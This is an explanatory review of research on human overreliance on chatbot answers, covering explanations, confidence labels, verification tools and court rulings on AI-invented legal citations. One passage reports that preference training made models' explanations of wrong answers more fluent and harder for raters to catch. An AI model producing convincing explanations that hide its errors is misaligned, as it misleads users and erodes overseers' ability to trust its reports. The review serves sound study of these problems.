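If explanations persuade more than they inform, giving people the evidence might make them less persuasive. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people and a fact-checking system built on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Each person saw eight claims with the system's verdicts, four of which were wrong. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. People had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

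One group read an explanation of the verdict that drew on the evidence. A second read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which listed the passages that made it more or less certain. A third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the system's certainty. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it, the first group's explanation quoted an article saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The second group's explanation noted which phrases in the articles agreed with the claim and which contradicted it.

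| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, reports a separate test on the wrong verdicts alone, which also found no significant difference (*p* = 0.307). Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people also have the evidence.

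The word "necessarily" is needed because the result is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found in their trivia experiment. Explanations of the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4 points over no explanation, compared with 4.6 points in the trivia experiment. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts each, chance could account for a difference of roughly 8 points.

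More strikingly, people read the evidence. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any, whereas most people in the trivia experiment never clicked on a source. It probably helped that the documents were in the same window and that explanations referred to particular passages. But explanations also led people to read less. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

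The experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance, because every group had it. People may have used few of the system's wrong verdicts partly because they could always choose "do more research", which is easier than declaring the system wrong. They read short extracts that the researchers had selected and described as reasonably reliable. The participants didn't know where the extracts came from, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality.

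The researchers chose the claims so that half of the high-certainty verdicts and half of the low-certainty verdicts were right. The certainty percentage was therefore unrelated to whether a verdict was right, but people still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A rule that ties wording to confidence will mislead people if the confidence doesn't track accuracy.

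### Scoring how well explanations expose errors

Experiments with people are slow, so developers would like a score that they can compute for any model. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes one for error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the explanation, and then a rater judges it with the explanation. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was correct:

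| | First judgment was wrong | First judgment was correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | The explanation should expose the error (*v*₁) | The explanation should not hide the error (*v*₂) |
| **Answer is right** | The explanation should remove the doubt (*v*₃) | The explanation should not create doubt (*v*₄) |

Each *v* is the share of judgments in that group that are correct with the explanation. The score is their average:

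*v* = ¼(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄).

If raters judge correctly in 30%, 80%, 70% and 95% of cases in the four groups, the score is 0.69. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, so their overall score is 0.5 no matter how accurate the model is. An explanation that never changes a rater's mind also scores 0.5.

The equal weights prevent a model from scoring well just by being right most of the time. But they mean that a score above 0.5 doesn't show that explanations help overall. Suppose someone judges 90% of answers correctly without explanations. After reading the explanations, they correct half of their mistakes but reverse a fifth of their correct judgments. The score is 0.65, even though their accuracy falls from 90% to 77%.

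The paper's small test with people suggests this is a practical concern. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Their accuracy was 0.836 without explanations and 0.809 with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. The students could often work out the answer themselves, unlike most of the people Palod and colleagues recruited.

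Three small commercial models supplied nearly all the other ratings. When they judged answers without being allowed to reason first, explanations raised their accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848. When both the models and the students had the explanation, their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this high, but the models and students still disagreed often.

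Model raters reacted quite differently in another experiment, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which had two models judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks, and meaningless filler text also raised their confidence. A model's ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what a person would learn from an explanation.

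### More accurate models, less revealing explanations

With that caveat, *Justified or Just Convincing?* found that more accurate models did not write more verifiable explanations. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have among the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because their explanations of wrong answers scored lower.

The researchers also followed two small open models through their training. Training on examples and preferences raised the accuracy of one, Tulu 3.1 8B, on school mathematics by as much as 56 points but hardly changed its verifiability score. Training on preferences, which teaches a model to write the responses that raters like better, made errors harder to spot. After it, raters who read an explanation caught 60% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one, down from 72%. The researchers suspect this training made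 the explanations of wrong answers more fluent.

They then rewrote the explanations without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal language and simpler language all lowered the scores on school mathematics and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Adding expressions of doubt to the least confident answers also had little effect. Hedging every answer usually worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful ones, because the models' confidence did not predict their errors well enough. Steyvers and colleagues did find an improvement, but their participants gave probabilities, which can become more accurate without any verdict changing.

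Two methods did raise the scores:

- In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the explanation with several alternative answers to the same question. It notes where they disagree and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. This raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083 on mathematics, but did not reliably help with factual questions.
- In oracle-rephrase, a stronger model checks each factual claim in the explanation, and the rewritten version marks the claims that are wrong or that the checker could not verify. This raised scores on factual questions by 0.026 to 0.086.

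Comparing a model's attempts at the same problem can expose a slip in a calculation, but correcting a fact the model has learned wrongly takes an outside source.

Oracle-rephrase therefore needs independent verification. The checker in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was only partly independent because it was another language model. A developer with a checker good enough to mark the errors in an explanation would often do better to use it to correct the answer. Marking errors makes most sense when the checker can identify a wrong step but can't determine the right answer.

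### Which constraints have evidence from users

Researchers have tested how some constraints affect people's judgments of answers. They have tested others only for how fast people can check an answer, or have not tested them with people at all. The table covers the constraints and experiments described so far.

| Constraint | What researchers measured with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Reliance on right and wrong answers | Usually fewer false answers accepted, but fewer errors caught on logic questions |
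| Shorter explanations | Confidence and discrimination | Less confidence, no loss of discrimination |
| Wording matched to confidence | Confidence, discrimination and people's own answers | Better ratings in a simulation, no better answers |
| Arguments on both sides | Judgments of right and wrong answers | Fewer wrong answers accepted than with one-sided explanations, but also fewer right ones |
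| Training against a small verifier | Speed and accuracy in judging mathematics solutions | Both improved for the helpful model |
| Exact quotations | Speed of checking and usefulness | Faster checking, less useful answers |
| Choosing evidence before writing | Effort of fact-checking | Less effort |
| Explaining only after a check | Nothing | Unknown |
| Steps that a program can run | Nothing | Unknown |
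| Rewriting to mark errors | Nothing, since only models rated the results | Unknown |

Exact quotations and checked calculations have the strongest technical guarantees, but none of these experiments tested whether they lead people to reject more false answers. They might not, since true quotations can accompany a false answer, as in the Brazil example.

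## Do sources, warnings and checking tools stop people from relying on false answers?

Developers can also leave a chatbot's answer and explanation unchanged and add a prompt to check them, such as a warning, link, highlight or button. In experiments, these additions often made people more doubtful, but less often led them to reject false answers. Some also led people to reject correct answers. The best result came from an experiment that highlighted the doubtful figure and let people check it in seconds.

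### General warnings

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe the evidence for such notices as weak and mixed. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how closely medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. When Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source of information, people trusted AI less in general, but specific false claims written by an AI still influenced them about as much.

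Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result from a disclaimer, though only on one of two tasks. Their 400 participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Each person saw one of four versions of the advice:

- the advice alone
- the advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- the advice with highlighting on words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability
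- an argument for an answer that never stated the answer, so people had to work it out

On law school admission questions, the researchers arranged for about half of the advice to be right. The table shows how often people switched to the advised answer when it differed from their first answer.

| Version | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
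| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

People who read the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often and right advice no less often, which is what a good control should achieve. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated seem to have made people warier of all advice. With highlighting, people switched to wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and to right advice 14 points less often. Highlighting therefore improves decisions only if less than 56% of the advice that people disagree with is right. When the answer is left unstated, the threshold is 70%. Both thresholds are rough, because the drops in switching to right advice were not statistically significant.

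In the other task, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, probably because people could do little to check the advice. The researchers had asked them not to use outside help, so they could only reconsider their answers. They could reread the passage for a logic question, but looking at the jar again would not reveal the hidden items.

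Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. A daily user of a chatbot sees the same notice hundreds of times a year, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded.

### Marking the doubtful detail

A general warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the user decide which one to check. A targeted warning identifies a kind of answer, or a part of one, that is more likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues find targeted warnings more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found in three domains that people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. For a chatbot, such a description might be "often wrong about percentages and shares", which would give a reader a reason to check the figure of two thirds in the answer about Brazil.

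The review found no experiment comparing how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content, such as medical advice and travel tips. Researchers have usually studied one topic at a time, so it is not known how much people already adjust their scrutiny to the topic without a warning.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) report the strongest result for highlighting in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. The tool usually got the first two comparisons right, but its first reply on the third comparison often contained a wrong measurement. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the other measurements highlighted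 in green.

On the third comparison, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red only and 58% of those who saw both colours. All three groups were highly accurate on the first two comparisons, so highlighting did not noticeably harm decisions when the tool was right.

According to the search logs, some people asked for the whole comparison in their first query. With plain text, only 2 of 19 of them asked a useful follow-up question, whether the reply was right or wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the second comparison and 15 of 31 on the third. The highlighting therefore led people to check more often, mostly when a check was needed.

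Spatharioti and colleagues gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison, so anyone who asked again would get the right figure. A real chatbot may well repeat its mistake. Even with this help, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong car.

Highlighting worked better for cars than for logic questions, probably because the red in the car task marked a number that people could look up again with one more query. In the logic task, it marked words within an argument, and people had no source to consult. A model can also give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, so a highlighted word isn't necessarily a doubtful fact.

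### Confidence labels and source icons

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 American users of AI. Each person studied a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of the following:

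- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence
- nothing

People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and rated their trust in the chatbot. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

The indicators had only small effects on the first ratings. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 for answers marked high confidence and 3.62 for those marked low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers assigned confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right, so an uninformative label affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The wrong drug answer recommended a starting dose of 500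 mg instead of 100 mg, a mistake few readers could have recognised.

After participants were told whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Trust rose by about half a point when the answer had been right and fell by 1.4 points when it had been wrong. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge chatbots by their accuracy. But a confidence label is of little use to someone who has been told whether the answer is right, and ordinary users rarely are told. The small effects before participants were told are therefore better evidence about daily use, although participants only rated a screenshot and never had to act on the answer.

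The experiment also provides only weak evidence that citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. People saw only screenshots, so they could not open the sources, and the icons appeared with both right and wrong answers. Any effect therefore came from the icons' presence alone. People who saw source icons trusted the chatbot significantly more than people who saw a percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw no indicator. One interviewee in the same project said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A direct test would attach a relevant source, an irrelevant one or none to the same answer. In the trivia experiment described earlier, relevant sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

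The interviews also suggested that confidence labels, which are meant to show people when to check an answer, could persuade some of them not to check. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The eight people interviewed also differed in how they read the percentages. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source.

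### A button that checks the answer

A product can also offer to do the checking. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each person asked the assistant one question from a list and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People then rated how credible the information was.

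*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of four designs. One displayed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, another required people to click a verification button before they could continue, a third made the button optional, and the last offered no way to verify the answer. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

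The result for people who clicked is hard to interpret because they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Suppose that half of the people with an optional button click it and rate the answer 3 out of 7, while the other half rate it 5, giving the group an average of 4. If people without a button also give an average of 4, the button has not changed the average rating, and those who clicked may have given lower ratings only because they already had more doubts.

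Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem, because chance decided who got a button. If people without a button gave an average of 4.5, the optional button would have lowered the average by half a point. Since only half of the people clicked, the effect on those who did would be

0.5/0.5 = 1 point,

as long as the button had no effect on people who ignored it.

The required button is even more informative because everyone had to click it, whether or not they were sceptical. McVerry does not report results for the two buttons separately, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in trust came from people who chose to check.

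All the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether a button would also make people doubt true answers. Liao and Sundar also found that people trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational, which suggests that a product's friendly tone could discourage the checking that its button encourages.

### Who checks when checking is optional

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could send the chatbot more messages, press a button to search Google or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

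Most of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Some of the 63 used other AI tools or questioned the chatbot further, and 13% of all participants did none of these things. People claim to check more than this. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers.

People with less trust in chatbots were much more likely to visit other sources. But the researchers measured trust only after the task, so some people may have lost trust because of what they found. The link between distrust and checking could also explain part of the drop in trust among people who clicked Liao and Sundar's optional button.

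People did not check the chatbot's wrong answers significantly more or less often than its right ones. Those who checked did so out of habit or general distrust, and nothing in the wrong answers helped them notice the errors. People were more likely to search the web when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but they judged this poorly, which led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

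Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers either. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources conflict, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results. People who searched could therefore find the same error on a website. The researchers cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

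Consulting other AI tools predicted more correct answers, but this correlation comes from six unusual questions, and people who use several AI tools may differ from others in many ways. Different models also often make the same mistakes, so the result doesn't show that asking a second chatbot is generally the better check.

### Less trust in the model, but no more editing

Sceptical people may still leave a model's text mostly unchanged. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a chatbot's answers and their source papers into single claims, then matches the two sets. It shows which of the answer's claims the papers support. Unlike a citation, it also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer leaves out. For the chatbot's answer about Brazil, that list might include the continent's total population.

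Twenty-six researchers at NASA did one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary interface that linked to source passages. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a roughly 300-word draft that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They could also ask a chatbot about the papers.

Participants' trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, a significant difference. But they edited the drafts about equally. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the edited drafts' similarity to the originals was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

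Participants had little time, and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The tool also annotated the chatbot's answers rather than the draft, so someone who noticed that an answer left out a claim still had to check whether the draft had the same gap and then write a correction.

The similarity score measures how much people edited, not whether they removed errors. People are right to keep an accurate sentence, and correcting one wrong number can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. The experiment therefore shows that trust can fall without people editing more, but it doesn't show that people kept false statements they had noticed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had barely used the system.

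### When a check is worth the time

The account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that someone may doubt an answer but not check it because the effort can outweigh the gain. A calculation shows how doubt can grow without making a check worthwhile.

Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, and *L* the time an uncaught error costs the user. On average a check saves *qdL*, so it pays the user only if

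*qdL* > *c*,

where *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, that an error costs 20 minutes and that a check catches 80% of errors. A check is then worth

0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes,

or 48 seconds. A three-minute check costs the user more than it saves.

Now suppose a warning doubles the user's estimate of the risk to 10%. A check is still worth only 1.6 minutes, and the estimate would have to reach about 19% before a three-minute check was worthwhile. The warning would therefore change the user's answers to a survey about trust without changing their behaviour.

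Making answers faster to check can reduce reliance on false ones more than making users more doubtful. If a link opened at the right sentence and checking took 30 seconds, checking would be worthwhile even at the original risk of 5%. This fits the car experiment, where people needed only one more query.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only when it lets people verify the answer, and they found that explanations rarely do. In the formula, a useful explanation lowers *c* or raises *d*. A fluent explanation that does neither may still lower the user's estimate of *q*, which makes checking seem less worthwhile.

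Targeted warnings raise the estimate of *q* only where the risk is high. Suppose a tool flags 10 of every 100 answers, and 3 of those 10 and 2 of the other 90 are wrong. Checking a flagged answer saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 minutes, more than the three minutes it takes. The table compares three policies for 100 answers, counting time spent on checks and time lost to uncaught errors. In the last column, the user sends each answer to 29 customers, each of whom also loses 20 minutes to an error.

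| Policy | Time lost if only the user bears the errors | Time lost if 30 people bear each error |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 100 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| Check flagged answers | 82 minutes | 1,590 minutes |
| Check every answer | 320 minutes | 900 minutes |

Checking only the flagged answers is best when errors affect only the user, but checking every answer is best when they affect 30 people. Even then, the user gains only 48 seconds from a three-minute check of a typical answer, because the rest of the benefit goes to the customers. A careful user might check anyway, but an employer can't count on it.

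Time and money don't fully explain why people check answers. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 for each correct answer, so each bonus equalled about 29 seconds' pay, yet 82 people searched ordinary websites for every question. A search button on each page encouraged checking, but some people also seem to care about being right. Respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey on average neither agreed nor disagreed that checking takes too much time. About 39% said that important or high-stakes subjects motivated them to check, which fits the idea that they respond to the consequences of a mistake.

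### Making people check

If users gain too little from checking, a product or an employer can require it. A system can withhold its advice until the person has answered alone, leave the final answer for the person to work out, or block the next step until the person has opened a source. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for designs that make people think before they accept advice. Blanchard and colleagues include an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced overreliance on an AI's suggestions about nutrition.

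Answering a question alone before seeing advice is not enough to stop people from relying on false answers. Everyone in the trial by Bo and colleagues did this, and people who then read the plain advice still often switched to wrong answers.

Leaving out the final answer had a stronger effect, but it also had drawbacks. When people estimated the contents of a jar, this version showed them the steps of GPT-4o's calculation but not the result. If any move towards the model's number counts as following its advice, the share of bad advice that people followed fell from 85% to 57%, but the share of good advice they followed also fell, from 91% to 67%. People also took nearly twice as long over this version as over the plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate. Many seem to have ignored the advice because working out the last step was too much trouble.

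Requiring people to use ordinary search would slow them down on every question, including those the AI gets right. In an earlier experiment with 90 people, Spatharioti and colleagues compared an AI search tool with an ordinary search engine on five pairs of cars. People took about 1.6 minutes per pair with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. Accuracy was similar on the first four pairs. On the fifth, which the researchers had chosen because the AI tool tended to get it wrong, 93% of people using the search engine chose the right car, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

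Over the five pairs, the search engine therefore took about nine extra minutes per person and prevented roughly 0.46 wrong choices, or about 20 minutes for each wrong choice prevented. That is worth the extra time for a business buying a delivery van, but not for someone settling an argument about cars. If the AI tool made mistakes less often, the search engine would prevent fewer wrong choices for the same extra time.

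Checks can also lead people to reject right answers. Suppose someone checks all 100 answers in the earlier example and wrongly rejects 10% of the 95 right ones. The checks catch 4 errors and save 80 minutes, but they cause 9 or 10 needless rejections. If each needless rejection adds five minutes of work, together they use up about 48 of the 80 minutes saved. The checks themselves take another five hours.

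People with five hours of checks to do are likely to rush them. If they spend 30 seconds on each answer and catch only 20% of errors, each check takes longer than the 12 seconds it saves the user. The organisation would still have a complete record of clicks, despite missing most of the errors. Checks would be harder to fake if people had to give the source and the figure they found instead of just clicking, but they would also take longer.

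An organisation can reduce the time spent on checking by requiring it only where an error would do serious harm or a tool has flagged a claim. But in the example with 29 customers, that policy would miss the two wrong answers among the 90 unflagged ones, and those errors would waste 1,200 minutes in total. Checking all 90 would take 270 minutes and save 960, so the employer should require it even though the checker would lose time on almost every answer.

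## What do laws, courts and professional rules require?

A user often gains too little from checking an answer to do it voluntarily, even when a mistake would harm other people far more than it would harm the user. Laws and professional rules can change that by holding someone responsible for mistakes. Many require a person to check what a model has written. Others require an organisation to disclose its use of AI or to explain a decision. American medical device law also sets a standard for explanations by exempting some clinical software if doctors can independently review the reasons for its recommendations.

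As of December 2026, courts routinely enforce duties to check language model answers. The European Union has postponed its main rules on human oversight until at least December 2027, which also delays the practical effect of its right to an explanation until then.

### The duty to check court filings

A lawyer's duty to check sources is older than AI. In American federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. The New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real broke this rule. The judge sanctioned two of them in 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

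Professional bodies have mostly applied existing duties to AI tools. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers that the amount of independent checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales tells them to check information from an AI tool before using it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a more specific rule in one southern US state, where filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

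*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the leading English ruling on invented citations. In it, the High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official collections of judgments or the databases of established legal publishers, so asking the chatbot again is not enough.

Hausfeld's *Fake it ‘til you… get referred to the SRA* describes two cases that a court heard together. In the first, a junior barrister misstated a housing law and cited five fictitious authorities. When the other side's solicitor queried the authorities, the claimant's lawyers dismissed the problems as "cosmetic errors". In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research done by his client.

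The court extended responsibility to people who had not written the filings. The New Law Journal (2025) reports that law firm partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties. Judges can order a lawyer to pay costs, strike out a case or refer the lawyer to a regulator.

The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using generative AI, as did the lawyer in *State v. Smith*, which Nebraska's Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that two citations were fictitious but could not explain where they had come from. The court did not need to find out, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. It removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the matter to its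 disciplinary counsel. Such a duty is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, because it is much easier for a judge to establish that a case doesn't exist than to establish how it got into a brief.

### Two invented cases in an extradition appeal

In *Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova, Romania* (2026), several people could have checked two false citations but did not catch them. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, was opposing two Romanian nationals' appeals against extradition.

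Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that in 2025 the CPS cited two nonexistent cases in its grounds of opposition. A junior barrister acting for the CPS then repeated the citations in another document. The court had both documents when it considered whether to let the appeals proceed, but nobody noticed the false citations. The junior barrister later raised questions internally, shortly before the appellants also raised questions. The CPS's written argument of February 2026 no longer relied on the two cases, but it did not tell the court that they were false.

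The CPS accepted that generative AI was the likely source, according to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026). Legal Futures reports that senior managers reviewed 78 cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar errors. The CPS also reminded its extradition lawyers of their duty to ensure submissions are accurate. The High Court upheld the extradition orders, and its ruling gives no sign that the judge considered further action under *Ayinde*.

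Searching a legal database for either case would have taken a minute or two. Each person who handled the documents may have assumed that someone before them had checked. The appellants' lawyers had the strongest reason to look, since finding that the other side had cited an invented case could only help their clients. Someone asking a chatbot about Brazil has no opponent with a reason to check the answer.

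In November, two High Court judges criticised another CPS prosecutor for citing an imaginary case. The case apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian. Two incidents in such a large organisation are weak evidence that the reminders failed.

### Do sanctions make lawyers check?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of such cases. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin mainly counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so the database omits false citations that nobody noticed. Hicks reports that more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers and that most of the others involve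 people representing themselves.

Other counts use different criteria. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a British tracker that includes suspected cases and reached its hundredth in October. Such lists can also overcount. Newsroom America reports that one tracker of documented AI incidents included *State v. Smith*, although the court never established that AI was responsible.

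The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had recorded 117 for the fourth, a pace that would bring the quarter to about 200. The latest figures may rise as he finds more cases. Meanwhile, AI use has grown, at least among young lawyers. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at American law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin told Robert that the decline is largely due to better models and tools, so it doesn't prove that sanctions work.

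Some penalties are severe, but most are much milder. *AI hallucinations in court* (heise online) reports that a federal court in Oregon ordered one lawyer to pay more than $100,000, and *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) describes the European Court of Human Rights banning a lawyer. Among the 50 latest cases in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 18 involved lawyers and 28 involved people representing themselves. The database lists a monetary penalty for nine of the lawyers, with a median of $2,500, and for none of the people representing themselves. Three of the 18 lawyers had used specialist legal products, but using them doesn't remove the duty to check.

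A fine raises the cost of an uncaught error, so the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the time applies here too. Suppose that a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so a $2,500 fine costs the equivalent of 500 minutes. If 1% of the citations in a draft are invented, and the court or an opponent notices half of them, looking up a citation saves

0.01 × 0.5 × 500 = 2.5 minutes

on average. That makes a one-minute search worthwhile.

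Checking that a real case supports the argument takes longer. Suppose that 2% of citations misdescribe a real case, that reading the case takes 30 minutes, and that the reading catches 80% of such errors. Even if someone else were certain to notice every error left in the brief, reading would save only

0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes.

On these assumptions, the fine gives lawyers a reason to confirm that a case exists but not to read it. Lawyers also have their reputations and their clients' interests to consider, but a court that wants them to read their sources may need larger penalties, or a rule that requires more than proof that a case exists. Hicks similarly says that Free Law Project's citation lookup finds the case, but the lawyer still has to read it.

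Some lawyers have left errors in their filings even after correcting them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that his filing contained made-up quotations from real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm. In another case, described by Masnick in June 2026, lawyers who had cited fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

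A duty to check can also fall on someone who has no time to do it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the brief's errors even though he had received it at the last minute. His approval was supposed to be a second check, but it could hardly have been thorough.

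The consequences are worse when a judge or arbitrator misses the error. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which the state's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. Invented law in a published judgment is especially dangerous because other lawyers may then find it in the official collections they are supposed to check their work against.

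### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

Most people who use a company's chatbot have no professional duty to check its answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

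The airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected this argument. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate, and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

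The chatbot had in effect cited a source that contradicted its answer. Moffatt could have found the error with one click, but the tribunal did not require him to check. This makes the party that can most easily prevent an error pay for it. An airline can correct one answer for thousands of customers, each of whom would otherwise have to check it. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and a claim for a few hundred dollars is rarely worth pursuing.

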